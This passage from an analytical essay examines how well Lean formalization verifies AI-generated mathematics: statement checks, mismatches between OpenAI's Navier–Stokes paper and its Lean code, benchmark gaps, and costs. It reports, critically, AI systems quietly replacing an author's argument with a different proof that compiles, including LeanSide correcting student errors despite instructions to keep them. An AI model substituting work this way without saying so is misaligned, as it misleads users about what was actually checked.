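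People can also write a second formalization independently and prove that the two are equivalent. This works well for definitions, because two equivalent definitions of "prime" have to agree on every number. It can be worthless for whole theorems, because in Lean's logic a true statement follows from anything. Any two proved theorems therefore imply each other, so Pythagoras's theorem is equivalent to 2 + 2 = 4. Comparator avoids this by requiring the same statement in both files. Even when the equivalence is meaningful, both authors may have made the same mistake.

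Mohammad and Sheikh automated a check based on expected consequences. Their software has a language model write "probes", statements that should or shouldn't be logically connected to the English theorem in particular ways. It translates the probes into Lean and gives a prover 30 seconds to establish each connection with the candidate formalization. To find useful probes, it makes a damaged copy of the theorem, for example, with two quantifiers swapped, and asks the model for a probe that would distinguish the copy from the original. The software then scores the candidate and, depending on the score, accepts it, rejects it or sends it to a human reviewer.

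The test used over 2,100 pairs of English and Lean statements, more than half of which had errors introduced by fixed rules. The table shows the share of faulty statements each method caught when it wrongly flagged about 3% of the correct ones (2% for compiling).

| Method | Faulty statements caught |
|---|---|
| Check whether the statement compiles | 11.4% |
| Check whether a prover can prove it | 41.2% |
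| Back-translation | 58.9% |
| Language model as judge | 63.3% |
| Probes | 89.6% |

(The paper's abstract gives 41.2% for compiling, but the results table lists that figure under provability.) On a separate set of 384 translations by an AI, agreement between the probes and human experts was 0.77, close to the 0.81 between two experts, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The AI translator's error rate fell from its usual 19.4% to 10.3% when it produced four versions and the probes selected the best, with a second attempt if all four scored badly.

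This workshop paper's figures are hard to rely on for two reasons. First, it defines faithfulness as provable equivalence to a statement that competent mathematicians would accept. The swapped version of the maximum theorem counts as faithful under that definition, because any two provable statements are provably equivalent. Second, the probes can be informative only because the prover often fails to find a proof within 30 seconds. The authors expect stronger provers to remove most of the remaining errors, but a perfect prover would prove any two theorems equivalent.

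The other weakness appears in a case the probes missed. The English statement said that a group homomorphism (a map that respects the group operation) is injective (never sends two elements to the same place) if its kernel is trivial (only the identity goes to the identity). The formal version replaced groups with monoids, which need not have inverses, and this made the statement false. For example, adding the two numbers in a pair of natural numbers sends only (0, 0) to 0, but it sends both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to 1. Mohammad and Sheikh treat the replacement as a harmless difference of convention that no probe could detect, but the method had passed a false statement as a faithful rendering of a true one. They advise using the method to decide what experts should read first, which seems right.

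### How much a person still has to read

An expert still has to check the formalization, but can skip most of a typical project. Yanahama and Sannai built Lean Atlas, which maps the dependencies among a project's definitions and theorems. The user picks a theorem, and the tool follows its dependencies but ignores anything that appears only in a theorem's proof. The kernel has checked the proofs, so nothing used only inside one can change what the theorem claims. The expert is left to read whatever appears in the theorem's statement, along with everything its definitions are built from.

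The reduction varies widely between projects. For the main theorem in a formalization of Carleson's theorem, a result about Fourier series, the list shrank from 1,963 items to 5. On average, readers would still have to check about 1% of the items behind a theorem in a project on the prime numbers, 4% in the Carleson project and 6% in one on Brownian motion. The figure was 31% for a physics library, 40% for six results from the formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, and 73% for a cryptographic scheme made up mostly of definitions. Yanahama and Sannai assume that Mathlib is correct, and they counted items but did not measure how long people take to read them.

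The Carleson project is evidence that checking a statement takes far less work than checking a proof. According to *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (2026), a reader who trusts Mathlib needs to read only 170 lines, less than a hundredth of the code. Other authors also organize their work for readers who want to check only the statements. *Pursuit of Truth and Beauty in Lean 4* (2026), a thesis, puts the code that readers of its largest project must trust in a separate file, and *EconCSLib* (2026), a library for economics and computation, includes material to help researchers compare formal statements with the papers they come from.

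A formal statement can be hard to check even when it is short. Kallel and El Louadi found that the statements made up only 0.263% of the Lean code for the ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026. But the statement files, which all imported Mathlib, still contained 218 definitions of their own. The file on one lattice problem had 40, including its own versions of Turing machines and the complexity class NP. A reader has to compare each definition with the standard one, and some of these comparisons require a specialist who also reads Lean.

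One of the ten results, a claimed counterexample to a conjecture of Alain Connes about algebras built from groups, was still in dispute four weeks after its release. A critic said that OpenAI's groups lacked a property that the conjecture requires. According to Kallel and El Louadi, the formal statement includes that property with its standard definition, so the kernel has already checked that the groups have it, and the objection should fail unless the kernel or the definition is wrong. Other parts of the 223-line file still need an expert's judgment. For example, the file defines a second property using only representations up to a certain size, and an expert has to decide whether leaving out the larger ones matters.

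In *AI-discovered proof on psi-integrals (with Lean formalizat.)*, Schmitt (2025) argued from his own experience that checking can take little effort. GPT-5 had solved a geometry problem of his, and he used AI tools to formalize about half of the argument without knowing any Lean beforehand. He said that a person could check the project's one theorem and about five definitions by hand, and that he was happy to let an AI fill in the rest. Eric Vergo then reorganised the code and counted about 18 declarations that had no proof for the kernel to check. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, asked him to add a warning that nobody should trust the main result without reading and understanding the file that contained those declarations.

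Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads the formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, replied to Schmitt that he had "always pushed back" against trusting AI with definitions. There is a good reason to treat definitions differently from proofs. The kernel rejects a wrong proof, but it accepts almost any definition that is grammatically in order. Buzzard would like Mathlib to become the standard source for every definition in use, so that many people have read each one. Timothy Chow objected that even Mathlib's definitions contain conventions that nobody would call standard. Its zeta function has the value (γ − log 4π)/2 at 1, where γ is a constant of about 0.577 and the real function has no value at all. (That comes to about −0.98, so it doesn't create a false zero.)

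The two views conflict less than they seem to. Schmitt agreed that AI was not yet reliable enough to formalize long theoretical constructions unsupervised, and Buzzard worries mostly about concepts that Mathlib lacks. Checking a statement takes little effort when the library already has the concepts, but otherwise it requires people who know both the research area and Lean, whom Buzzard calls "a rare breed" in *Accelerating mathematics*. Reading Lean is also a barrier. Three of the six students who looked at the code in the *LeanSide* interviews got little from it, even after an introduction to the syntax. In Rute's discussion, Chow said that an average referee would find it very hard to confirm that a Lean theorem matches the one in a preprint, and that famous open problems are easier to check.

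Buzzard suggested dividing the work on definitions between a person and an AI. Schmitt's problem was about moduli spaces, whose points represent curves, and Mathlib had no definition of them. Even proving that these spaces exist is hard. The person would write down the properties such a space must have, and the AI would try to prove that one exists. The kernel would check the AI's proof, so experts would have to read only the person's description.

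## Does a formal proof vouch for the written proof beside it?

Even when a formal statement is right, the paper published alongside the Lean code may contain mistakes. On September 8th OpenAI released a paper and a Lean formalization of its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems. The problem is whether a fluid's initially smooth motion can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) concludes that it can. When a smooth force pushes a fluid at rest, the fluid's speed can grow without limit within a finite time, although its energy stays finite.

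Scientific American reported that certification in Lean "all but guarantees" the proof's correctness. This is a fair description of the Lean proof, but the kernel didn't check anything in the 166-page paper. (Whether OpenAI proved the right theorem is a separate dispute. The proof seems to qualify for the prize only through a "controversial loophole", according to Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*)

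### Proving a theorem and translating a proof

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, distinguish two tasks that are both called autoformalization. The first is to find any proof that Lean accepts for a theorem that already has a correct Lean statement, using a written proof as a guide. The second is to translate the written text itself, so that every definition, lemma and step keeps its meaning. Only a faithful translation shows whether the written argument is right.

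They illustrate the difference with a small theorem, which states that *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is at least 0 whenever *x* is at least −1. The theorem is true, but they wrote a wrong proof that factors *p*(*x*) as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and claims that both factors are nonnegative for these values of *x*. Trying *x* = 0 exposes both errors, because *x* − 1 is then negative and the product is −1, although *p*(0) is 1.

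They gave this argument to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and asked for it as a Lean proof that compiles. The model worked out the right factors and returned a correct proof. One such proof is:

```lean
theorem cubic (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) :
    0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have h : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [h]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
```

The line beginning with `have` gives the correct factorization, in which *x* − 1 is the squared factor. Lean would have rejected the wrong factorization there. So an author who sent the model the wrong proof and got back code that compiles might conclude that Lean had confirmed the argument, when the model had replaced it.

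A correct proof can also change in translation. For a symmetric matrix *A*, the trace of *A*² (the sum of its diagonal entries) is never negative. The written proof in their second example first changes coordinates so that only the diagonal entries of *A* can be nonzero. GPT-6 Astra's Lean version skips this step and shows that the trace is the sum of the squares of all of *A*'s entries. Both proofs are valid, but Lean checked only the model's proof.

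Bastounis and colleagues attribute these results to how such systems work. The AI drafts a Lean proof using the written proof as a guide, submits it to Lean, and revises it until Lean accepts it. Nothing in this loop checks whether the Lean proof still follows the written proof's reasoning. If the written proof is wrong, a faithful translation can never pass, so the system can succeed only by finding a different proof.

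### The Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code

OpenAI produced the written proof and the formal proof separately. According to the company, agents running an unreleased model found the proof in about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model, then formalized and verified it in another 17. OpenAI describes the code as formalizations of "the results presented in" the paper. In a study posted online on October 6th, Bastounis and colleagues compared the paper with the code and found places where they don't match.

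The first is an estimate about functions on a torus, which is a square with its opposite edges joined. It involves solving an equation in which the derivative of an unknown function in one fixed direction equals a given function *F*, then bounding the solution and its derivatives up to some order *m*. The bound requires control of the derivatives of *F* up to order *m* + 4 in the paper and *m* + 5 in the Lean code.

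The difference comes from how the two proofs add up waves. Both break *F* into waves of different frequencies, and solving the equation can enlarge a wave of frequency *k* by a factor of about 1 + |*k*|. Controlling four extra derivatives of *F* makes the waves shrink like (1 + |*k*|)⁻⁴ before this enlargement and (1 + |*k*|)⁻³ after it, once the *m* derivatives of the solution have been allowed for. In two dimensions, a sum of such terms is finite if the power is greater than 2, so four extra derivatives are enough. The Lean proof uses a more general result that needs a power of 4, so it requires one more derivative.

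The paper's short argument for its stronger estimate looks right, but Lean's acceptance of the weaker estimate is not evidence for the stronger one. Other Lean results about the same step also require five derivatives.

The second disagreement is in a proof that two solutions of the constructed fluid problem must have the same velocity. One step bounds the effect of pressure near the edge of a large ball. In the paper, this bound depends on the size of the difference between the two velocities, while in Lean it also depends on how steeply that difference varies from place to place. The paper has an inequality relating the two quantities, but that inequality can't remove the extra term, so Bastounis and colleagues call the two bounds hard to compare.

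The arguments also differ: the paper uses a published theorem about the operators that recover pressure from velocity, while the Lean proof uses a simpler fact about the same operators and an inequality involving the steepness. The Lean result is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment, whereas the paper's bound may fail at exceptional moments.

A reader still has to check the paper's derivation of its bound, even if Lean has verified that the velocities are equal. If they are equal, their difference is zero and the bound becomes 0 ≤ 0, so a formal proof of their equality would guarantee that the bound is true. But the paper uses the bound to prove that the velocities are equal, so it needs a derivation that doesn't assume this.

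Bastounis and colleagues showed GPT-6 Astra both disagreements, and its answer matched theirs each time, after about three minutes. This adds little, because they had written in each prompt that they suspected a mistranslation. The Lean code is stronger evidence, and they reproduce it so that readers can compare it with the paper. They also predict substantial mistranslations in OpenAI's companion proof about the Euler equations (Navier–Stokes without viscosity), but they base this on a preliminary look and give no worked examples.

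They do not claim that the theorem is false or that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times, and OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that the company confirmed the discrepancy, which the team had noticed only after two weeks of detailed checking. OpenAI's explanation is plausible. If it is right, both proofs could be correct, but Lean hasn't checked the one in the paper.

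### A translation problem harder than the halting problem

Bastounis and colleagues argue that no AI system, however capable, can guarantee faithful translations in general, because it would have to resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. They compare this with the halting problem, which is to decide for any computer program whether it will ever stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can solve it.

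Their example is a textbook that numbers all the polynomials with integer coefficients in a fixed set of variables. The author picks one of them, *p*, and defines *N* as the smallest natural number *n* for which *p*(*n*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets *r* = 1/(*N* + 1) and remarks that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1.

The algebra is trivial, but *r* exists only if *N* does. Suppose the equation is *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *n* = 0. For every *n* it has the solution *x*₁ = *n* and *x*₂ = 0, so neither *N* nor *r* exists. Lean can accept a translation anyway, because its function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. This sets *N* to 0 and *r* to 1. Bastounis and colleagues count this as a mistranslation and say a trustworthy system should decline to translate the passage.

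Their theorem is that no algorithm, even one that can consult an oracle for the halting problem, can decide for every such polynomial whether *N* exists, provided there are at least nine unknowns *x*. Confirming that a particular *n* works requires ruling out infinitely many possible solutions, which is as hard as the halting problem. The oracle could settle this for one *n* at a time, but there are infinitely many *n* to try, and if none works, the search never ends.

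The proof makes this precise using the known result that polynomial equations can encode computer programs. The question of whether *N* exists then becomes whether a program runs forever on at least one input, which mathematicians already knew to be harder than the halting problem. More elaborate definitions of *N* make the problem harder still, without limit.

The theorem assumes that the translator is an algorithm that, for every polynomial in the list, either translates faithfully or correctly declares that no translation is possible. It can't return "I don't know", and it can't state the existence of *N* in Lean as a separate claim and leave it unproved. This last restriction is questionable, because stating that a number exists doesn't require knowing whether it does. A Lean file with an explicit `sorry` at that point would arguably record faithfully what the textbook's author took for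 granted.

The theorem rules out a translator that is always right and never declines to answer, but it matters little for ordinary papers. Authors usually prove that the objects they define exist, and a translator can ask for a proof when they don't. Programmers likewise prove that particular programs stop, although no method works for all programs. The theorem also doesn't explain the Navier–Stokes disagreements, since a careful reader can tell *m* + 4 from *m* + 5.

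Attempts to translate whole books are better evidence about practice. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had turned 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Bastounis and colleagues quote objections from the Lean community's forum. Jack McCarthy looked at one book for which Meta reported 56% of the target statements as formalized, and he couldn't find a formalized statement without a fatal error. Brian Nugent thought that the algebraic geometry results Meta had proved were exactly those already in Mathlib. Meta had checked for faithfulness, mostly with other AI systems. These comments cover individual books, so they don't give an error rate for all 26, but they show that checks by AI can miss serious mistakes.

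### Checking the steps as written

A system can preserve more of the author's argument if it states each step's claim formally before trying to prove any of them. *LeanSide*, the system for checking students' proofs, first splits a student's text into its smallest separate claims and turns each into its own Lean statement, with `sorry` in place of the proof. A prover then tries to prove the statements one by one. If a step is false and the translation is faithful, the prover fails at that step, and the student learns where the problem is.

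Another component translates each Lean statement back into English without access to the student's text, so it can't mask a mistranslation by copying the student's wording. The student can then compare this translation with the original.

The researchers tried LeanSide in an undergraduate linear algebra course. Students submitted 137 proofs in 23 usable sessions, and experts compared the steps with the Lean code. The table gives their main findings.

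| What the experts examined | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct steps translated unfaithfully | 18 of 1,038 (about 2%) |
| Incorrect steps translated unfaithfully | 22 of 117 (about 19%) |
| Correct steps, faithfully translated, that LeanSide rejected | 40 of 1,020 (about 4%) |
| Fully correct proofs marked as containing an error | 11 of 56 (about 20%) |

Incorrect steps, which are the ones a checker most needs to preserve, were about ten times as likely to be mistranslated as correct ones. In 12 cases, the student had made a slip, such as leaving out a transpose, so the dimensions of two matrices didn't match. Even the statement of such a step wouldn't compile in Lean. The system kept revising the statement until it compiled, which corrected the student's mistake, although it had been instructed to preserve mistakes. This is the same kind of silent correction as in the cubic example, but within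 a single step.

Students caught many of these changes. They agreed with the experts on 83% of the unfaithful steps and 87% of the faithful ones, though none of them knew enough Lean to write a proof in it. But they were judging their own arguments and knew what they had meant, an advantage that someone checking an AI's research paper doesn't have.

The system's prover also used a library of small lemmas prepared for the course's questions, which a research paper wouldn't provide. Even so, it sometimes rejected valid steps that followed an unexpected route. ProofFlow, which *LeanSide* describes as related work, represents a proof as a graph of which claims depend on which. A formal proof can then be compared with the written one on its overall structure as well as its individual claims.

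Translating the accepted Lean proof back into English would not show that the original research paper was right either, though it could be a good way to produce a new paper. Bastounis and colleagues point out that somebody would still have to check that the English version matches the Lean proof and that its reasoning matches the original paper's.

### What a reader can infer from a Lean repository

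If the formal statement is right and the formal proof has passed the checks described earlier, a reader can believe the theorem. This supports the paper's conclusion, but the paper may still reach it through a false lemma or an invalid step, as in the cubic example.

How much this matters depends on what the reader wants from the paper. An engineer who only needs the final theorem can ignore the written proof. A mathematician who wants to use the four-derivative estimate elsewhere has to check the paper's argument for it or settle for the five-derivative version verified in Lean. Each lemma has to be compared with its formal version separately, because one match doesn't guarantee another.

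Readers who want to learn the method are the most at risk from errors in the written proof. According to Hindustan Times, mathematicians have been working through OpenAI's paper because its Lean formalization convinced them that the proof was worth understanding. They may be right to trust the theorem and still spend weeks on a passage that Lean never checked. Bastounis and colleagues therefore recommend that such papers go through the same peer review as any others.

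The order in which authors now publish makes this more likely. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) observes that Lean has become a kind of time-stamp that people use to claim a theorem before they have written it up in a way that others can follow. A reader can't assume that an explanation written later describes the proof that Lean checked. The authors have to show which Lean result corresponds to each lemma in the written proof and where the two differ.

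## How much worse do AI systems do when they must prove things formally?

A model that can prove a theorem in ordinary mathematical language may be unable to write a proof of it that Lean accepts. The formal–informal gap is the difference between a model's success rates at these two tasks on the same problems. The larger the gap, the more correct results people lose by accepting only formal proofs.

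The best-known early results come from different systems, so they don't measure how much worse AI does when it must prove things formally. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with formal proofs, after people had translated the problems into formal language (Jana, Kale and colleagues, 2025, *PROOFBRIDGE*). A year later an experimental OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard in ordinary language, without tools. Three former Olympiad winners graded its proofs (The Decoder, *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*).

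Comparing the same model's formal and informal proofs can also mislead. If another language model grades the informal proofs, it may pass flawed ones, which makes the gap look too large. The number of attempts also matters. A model with a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt has an 81% chance of succeeding at least once in 32. Extra attempts help more with formal proofs, because Lean can identify the ones that work, while someone must still check the informal proofs to find which are right. But if the model gets only one attempt at an informal proof and many at a formal one, the gap will look too small. Tools can distort the comparison too, since a model that can run Lean and search Mathlib has a big advantage over the same model writing from memory.

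### One model, two kinds of proof

*MA-ProofBench* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of proof on 200 theorems from analysis, the branch of mathematics that deals with limits, continuity and infinite processes. Level I has 100 exercises from undergraduate textbooks, and Level II has 100 problems from PhD exams at leading universities. Experts wrote the Lean statements with some help from AI, so the models had to supply only the proofs. Three other experts translated each statement back into ordinary mathematics, and at least two had to approve it.

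In the formal test, 14 models wrote complete Lean proofs without being able to see the error messages and revise. The three proprietary models had eight attempts per problem and the others had 32. Within eight attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 proved 16% of Level I problems and 5% of Level II problems. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 13% and 5%, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 proved 6% and 3%. The best specialized prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, proved 6.9% and 0.4%.

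For the informal test, three of the open models wrote one proof per problem in ordinary language, and GPT-5.5 graded each proof 0, ½ or 1. Each level has 100 problems. The table shows how many informal proofs got full marks and for how many problems Lean accepted at least one of 32 attempts.

| Model | Level I, informal | Level I, Lean | Level II, informal | Level II, Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
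| GLM-5.1 | 90 | 1 | 75 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 85 | 7 | 66 | 2 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 66 | 1 | 42 | 0 |

The published success rates imply that Lean accepted just 2 of GLM-5.1's 3,200 attempts at Level I, both on the same problem.

GPT-5.5 may have graded too leniently, but that can't explain a gap this large. If half of the 90 proofs it passed were wrong, GLM-5.1 would still have 45 correct informal proofs, compared with one formal proof. The difference in the number of attempts doesn't explain the gap either, because it favoured the formal side.

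None of the three models has a small gap. Pu and colleagues did not run the informal test on GPT-5.5, Gemini or Claude, so the study doesn't show how much of their failure was due to Lean and how much to the mathematics. DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse than GLM-5.1 in ordinary language but better in Lean, which suggests that skill in Lean is partly separate from mathematical skill.

More attempts would probably not have helped much. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 6.5% of single attempts at Level I. If every problem had been equally hard for it, it would have solved about 42% of them in eight independent attempts, but it solved only 16%. It must have proved a few theorems repeatedly and nearly always failed on the rest.

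### Missing lemmas and unfamiliar definitions

Part of the difficulty lies in the intermediate results that a proof needs. *TheoremBench* (Pham, Karimov and colleagues, 2026) tested four small provers on two versions of classical theorems. The first version gave the model only the final theorem. The second also let it assume earlier results used in an existing Lean proof. Each model had 64 attempts.

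DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proved 5.3% of the theorems without the extra lemmas and 26.3% with them. Goedel-Prover-V2-8B rose from 5.3% to 12.3% and Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B from 5.3% to 7.0%, while an older Goedel model stayed at 3.5%. So the best of these models failed to prove many theorems because it couldn't find or prove the lemmas, but even with the lemmas it failed on almost three-quarters of the theorems. Pham and colleagues ran no informal test, so these scores show where provers struggle in Lean but don't measure how much worse they do there than in informal proofs.

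How well AI systems prove things formally also depends on the definitions used. Terence Tao has written a Lean version of his textbook *Analysis I* that builds ideas such as sequences and limits from scratch, often without using Mathlib's definitions. *TaoBench* (Taylor, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) took 150 exercises from it and restated each one in Mathlib's terms. People experienced in Lean checked that the two versions were mathematically equivalent and corrected 33 of the translations. The models received the definitions they needed for Tao's version.

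| Model | Attempts | Mathlib's definitions | Tao's definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 128 | 72.7% | 49.3% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 128 | 69.3% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8 | 70.0% | 47.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 8 | 64.7% | 52.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 60.7% | 46.0% |

The specialized provers lost about 26 percentage points on average, and the three general-purpose models lost between 13 and 23. Taylor and colleagues conclude that provers generalize poorly to definitions they haven't seen in training. Unfamiliar definitions are probably only part of the explanation, because equivalent statements can take different amounts of work to prove. When a textbook gives its own definition of a limit, Mathlib's theorems about limits don't apply directly, so the model has to prove the basic facts again or show that the two definitions agree.

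The models in this test date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Still, research papers often introduce their own definitions, so a prover's score on problems written entirely in Mathlib's terms will tend to overstate how well it does on new research.

### Why a correct argument can fail in Lean

Pu and colleagues examined a sample of failed proofs from three models. Most of the proofs either referred to things that Mathlib doesn't contain or left part of the argument unproved. Some models guessed theorem names from Mathlib's usual naming pattern. Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly left its Level II proofs unfinished.

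Sometimes Lean's library, Mathlib, lacks the concept an exercise needs. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *LEAN-GAP*, had six AI systems translate the statements of all 1,966 exercises in a graduate algebra textbook into Lean. All six failed on the same 60 exercises, and 39 of these came from advanced chapters for which Mathlib lacks some of the definitions. Even a model that interprets such an exercise correctly can't state it in Lean without first building the missing theory. A few of the book's exercises are about constructing a regular 17-sided polygon with a straightedge and compass. The argument is geometric, and even defining such a construction properly in Lean would take significant effort.

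Volunteers keep renaming lemmas and reorganizing definitions in Mathlib, so even for concepts the library contains, a model trained on last year's code will write lines that no longer compile. Lee and colleagues say this explains many of the 89 exercises that their best system failed. Jana and colleagues add that Lean versions are not backward compatible, which makes older training examples less useful.

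People also leave out steps that Lean requires. One Level I theorem in MA-ProofBench concerns a function *f* whose absolute value has a finite integral. It states that the integral of |*f*| over a set *E* can be made as small as one likes by making the measure of *E* (its size) small enough. On paper, the measure and the integral are both numbers, but Mathlib gives the measure a different type from an ordinary real number because a measure can be infinite. Converting infinity to a real number gives 0, so a proof that moves between the two types may have to show that the measure is finite, which no human reader would ask for. Pu and colleagues found that confusing these two types was the most common type error in analysis.

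Models have also been trained on far less Lean than ordinary mathematics. Jana and colleagues point out that training examples pairing an informal proof with a formal proof of the same theorem are especially scarce, and they assembled 38,900 pairs to help fill the gap. One result in MA-ProofBench suggests that training on Lean proofs matters. Nemotron-3-Nano, a small model that uses only about 3 billion parameters at a time, had trained on many Lean proofs and proved 3.6% of Level I within eight attempts, while the much stronger GLM-5.1 proved 0.4%.

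### Letting the model talk to Lean

A model with access to Lean can easily fix many of these errors. If it invents a theorem's name, Lean reports an unknown identifier, and the model can search Mathlib for the real one. If a proof is too long to write at once, an agent (a model that works in a loop with tools) can split it into lemmas, put `sorry` in place of each proof, then prove the lemmas one at a time. MA-ProofBench gave its models none of this help, so its scores are weak evidence of what an agent could do.

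Lee and colleagues measured how feedback affects the translation of statements into Lean. With one attempt, GPT-5 produced at least one statement that compiled for 44.1% of the exercises. Codex, an OpenAI agent that also ran on GPT-5, reached 95.5% by resubmitting its code along with Lean's error messages until the code compiled or it ran out of attempts. But Claude Opus 4.7 judged only 51.2% of Codex's files faithful, compared with 45.1% of GPT-5's. Lean's messages helped Codex fix the errors that Lean can detect, but did little to help it preserve the meaning of the statements.

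Lean's feedback should be more useful for proofs than for statements. If someone else has supplied the statement, the proof only has to pass Lean's check, which is what Lean's messages are about.

Lean's website hosts a leaderboard of hard theorems that usually have a published informal proof and can be stated mostly with Mathlib's existing definitions. The organisers hoped that most of them would be too hard, at launch, for publicly available models and simple agents. Comparator checks every solution. On June 1st 2026, ByteDance's Seed Prover led with 45 problems solved. By September 2nd, Axiom Prover led with 264. These counts are not success rates, since the organisers add problems over time and the participants choose what to submit.

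The strongest systems have also formalized new research. According to a statement quoted in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (thezvi), the same model found the arguments for the ten results that OpenAI released in August and then formalized them. Quartz (2026) reports that the ten Lean proofs contain no `sorry`. In September, OpenAI followed with a Lean proof of its Navier–Stokes result.

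The best systems can now formalize some very hard mathematics, but this doesn't show that the gap between their informal and formal performance has closed. OpenAI chose which ten results to announce, and Willison (2026) noted that the company hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had tried without success. None of the benchmarks above has both an informal and a formal score for these systems.

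### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's October 6th release is a less selective sample, because the company did not wait for Lean proofs before publishing. An unreleased model worked on about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. A family can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, which cites Scientific American.

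OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of release because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims. The total of 17 manuscripts with known problems is surely a minimum, because few people could have read much of the collection by then. Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some of the proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the results without Lean proofs.

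Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results left after the withdrawals had Lean proofs. Hindustan Times had earlier counted formal code for 127 of the 372 problems, or 34%. The two outlets may have counted different things, or OpenAI may have added proofs in between, as it had promised.

On November 29th Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave the share as about 42%. Either OpenAI had added few proofs to the repository since October or the figure was out of date.

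OpenAI's 42% is the share of published results that have a Lean proof. It isn't the model's success rate at formalization, which would require the number of attempts. If a result has no Lean proof, the AI may have tried and failed to formalize it, or nobody may have tried yet. Mathlib may lack the necessary definitions, or the informal proof may be wrong, in which case the failure to formalize it is a good thing. The figure also excludes the problems that the model couldn't solve at all. There are thousands of these failures, and Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish them.

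If the formal statements are faithful, AI systems can formalize at least 42% of these results, because they have already done so.

The share may also vary a lot by field. Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 of the manuscripts in number theory, his own area. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he found seven relevant and only one formally verified. This is a small sample selected by one person, but its share is far below 42%.

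### What a formal-only rule would lose

If an AI's mathematics were accepted only with a Lean proof, open models that write their proofs in one go would lose almost all their results in analysis. Across the two levels of MA-ProofBench combined, GLM-5.1 would drop from 165 results to 1, Qwen3 from 108 to 1, and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 151 to 9. That is a loss of 94% to 99%, even with 32 attempts at each formal proof. The loss of correct results would be somewhat smaller, because some of the lost results would be wrong ones that GPT-5.5 had passed.

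The loss is harder to estimate for proprietary models used in the same way. GPT-5.5 would fail to formally prove 84% of the undergraduate theorems and 95% of the PhD-level ones within eight attempts, but it might also have failed to prove some of these in ordinary language.

With the best agents of late 2026, a rule requiring formal proofs can be met without losing any results when it covers only a few that a company considers important enough to formalize. It would hold back more results from a large and varied collection. Applied to OpenAI's October release, it would have held back about 58% of the main results.

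Differences between fields probably depend most on what Mathlib contains. Pu and colleagues describe algebra and elementary number theory as easier to formalize than measure theory, complex analysis and functional analysis. But they have informal scores only for analysis, so the size of the gap in other fields is uncertain. Even within algebra, Lee and colleagues found that definitions were missing for advanced topics. Buzzard's sample suggests that research in number theory can be much harder to formalize than the exercises. Performance would drop most in subjects that rely on new concepts or geometric constructions, where somebody has to build the definitions first.

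These estimates assume that each model has to formalize its own work, but a formal-only rule doesn't require that. One OpenAI model found the Navier–Stokes proof and another formalized it. Similarly, a stronger prover might be able to formalize many of GLM-5.1's 90 informal proofs in Lean. The rule would then delay many results rather than permanently exclude them, and the size of the loss would depend on the best formalizer available and on how long people are willing to wait.

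Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks OpenAI should have started by announcing only the manuscripts that had Lean proofs. The other 58% could have followed as their Lean proofs were finished. Trying to formalize the step with the sign error would probably have exposed the error before publication.

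## What does formalization cost?

Whether a formal proof is worth waiting for depends on how much work it takes to write, check and maintain. AI has greatly reduced some of this work but left other parts almost unchanged.

| Cost | Effect of AI so far |
|---|---|
| Writing the formal statement | AI can draft it, but a person still has to confirm it |
| Building missing definitions | Much cheaper, especially for definitions used only inside the proof |
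| Filling in the proof | Much cheaper |
| Checking the proof | More computer time, because AI-written proofs tend to be longer |
| Reviewing the result | Still needs scarce experts |
| Maintaining it as Lean and Mathlib change | More code to repair, though AI may be able to repair it |

(Encoding a proof for spot checks would be a further cost.)

### The de Bruijn factor

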